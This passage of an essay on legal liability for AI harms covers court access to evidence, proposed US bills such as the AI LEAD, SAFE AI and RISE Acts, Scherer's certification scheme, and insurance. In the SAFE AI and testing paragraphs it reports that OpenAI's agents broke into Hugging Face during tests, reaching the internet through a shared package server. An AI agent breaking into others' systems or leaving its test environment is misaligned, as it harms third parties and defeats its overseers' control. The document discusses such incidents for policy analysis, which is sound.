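Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe another obstacle for American claimants, a "Catch-22" in which they must justify a request for access to evidence with information that only access would provide. They examined 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21. In one of the exceptions, a New Jersey court noted that the developer had written six of the seven validation studies offered as proof that the program worked.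 The defence could also point to a similar program, whose source code was available only because another court had ordered its release. That code showed a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt.

Those disputes were about secrecy, since experts can read source code. With a neural network, it may be more useful to let a claimant run the model. Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often replace another. With enough computing power, Katrin's expert might learn enough from reading the logs and prompting the model, without receiving the weights. But this is possible only if the company kept the version that failed.

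The AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025 by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let claimants infer a defect from circumstantial evidence, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. A claimant alleging a bad design would still have to show a feasible alternative. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have also called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, partly to discourage attacks by rogue agents.

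The draft SAFE AI Act goes further on rogue behaviour. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a law, Hugging Face could have relied mainly on access records showing that OpenAI's agents broke in. It would not have had to show why they did it or what OpenAI should have foreseen, and OpenAI could hardly have disputed that the attack was unintended.

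Much would depend on the bill's final wording, including who pays when a customer's careless setup contributes to the harm. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they published an outline on November 19, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would also include safety requirements and emergency powers, so the sponsors do not share Sacks's view that liability is enough.

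### Certification in exchange for lighter liability

Scherer proposed a middle course in 2016. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe but could not ban uncertified ones. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence, whereas a company selling an uncertified system would be strictly liable. Victims of an uncertified system could recover their full losses from any company that helped develop, distribute, sell or operate it.

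Developers seeking certification would have to give the agency their source code, test results and other safety information, and the agency would run its own tests. If every company responsible for a certified system were insolvent, a successful claimant could claim any unpaid damages from a fund run by the agency. After any successful negligence claim over a certified design, the agency would have to publish a report like those on air accidents.

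The plan gives companies a strong reason to cooperate. Suppose a company's agents cause $100 million of harm a year, and victims can prove negligence in cases that account for a fifth of it. Strict liability would cost the company up to $100 million, and negligence about $20 million, so it would pay up to $80 million a year for certification. But if certification did not make the agents safer, victims would bear that $80 million of harm themselves. This is more likely when systems are opaque, because the agency has more trouble finding faults and victims have more trouble proving negligence. Certification should probably reduce a company's liability less when the agency's tests are weak.

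Scherer would also exempt testing from strict liability if developers followed the agency's rules, which might require them to keep systems off networked computers. OpenAI's tests would have broken such a rule because its agents could reach the internet through a shared package server.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a later bill, offers a similar exchange without an agency. It would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed information about their training data and testing. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project tentatively endorsed the bill but pointed out that a company could accept liability and keep its secrets. A developer that expected few successful lawsuits might prefer to do so.

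### Harm that lawsuits cannot deter

A company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a developer worth $20 billion could buy a $500 million precaution that reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion, but the developer's by at most $200 million, because the developer cannot lose more than $20 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to buy the precaution. Liability has this problem even if every victim can prove their case.

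Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to nuclear power and vaccines for solutions. Private insurers cover nuclear accidents up to a ceiling, and governments often cover larger losses. Public schemes compensate people injured by vaccines. Such arrangements can pay victims, but a developer has even less reason to prevent the worst disasters if its government pays for them. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should accept this risk for technologies that, unlike vaccination, do not clearly provide a public good.

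Small losses spread across many people can escape liability too. If an agent costs each of 10 million people €20, the total harm is €200 million, but nobody will spend €5,000 on a lawsuit to recover €20. Group lawsuits help when the victims can show a common cause. Liability is also harder to establish across borders. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely connected him with a foreign bribery scandal. Even with one victim and one false claim, it was unclear which country's courts and laws would apply, and he did not pursue the case.

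Courts are also slow, and a developer may have replaced a model several times before a verdict on it. Scherer adds that a ruling in one American state does not bind courts in another, so the law on a new technology can remain unclear for years. Lawyers choose cases for their likely payout, which may draw them to visible accidents such as car crashes and away from more dangerous systems. Cen and colleagues say that many AI cases settle or end before trial, so other developers may learn little from them. A company can still respond to the threat of a lawsuit before any verdict, but only if it can guess what courts will require.

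### Strict liability and insurance

Supporters of liability can answer some of these objections by combining strict liability with insurance. Under strict liability, a court does not have to decide which precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. The developer decides this itself, using information that regulators may lack, and pays if it is wrong. It therefore has a reason to study its models, narrow an agent's permissions, or keep a system off the market if it can't make the risk low enough.

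An insurer can similarly encourage precautions using only claims data, without understanding the model. If agents that ask for confirmation before deleting files lead to half as many claims, the insurer can charge less to cover them. Tran reports that major insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors, and notes that insurance can compensate victims without first settling which company in a long supply chain was at fault.

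Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, and it is harder to provide when many products use the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing €100,000 in a year. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and share its one hidden flaw, the insurer can expect no claims in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 claims in the other. The average cost is €1 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay €100 million at once. Even after decades without a claim, it would also have little evidence of whether it had set the right price.

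An insurer worried about such a flaw could demand test results, incident records and the right to inspect before offering cover. It would then be doing some of a regulator's work, with its own money at stake. But a developer could refuse and go without insurance unless the law made it compulsory. If the law did, a legislature would have to decide how much cover to require before anyone had suffered the loss.
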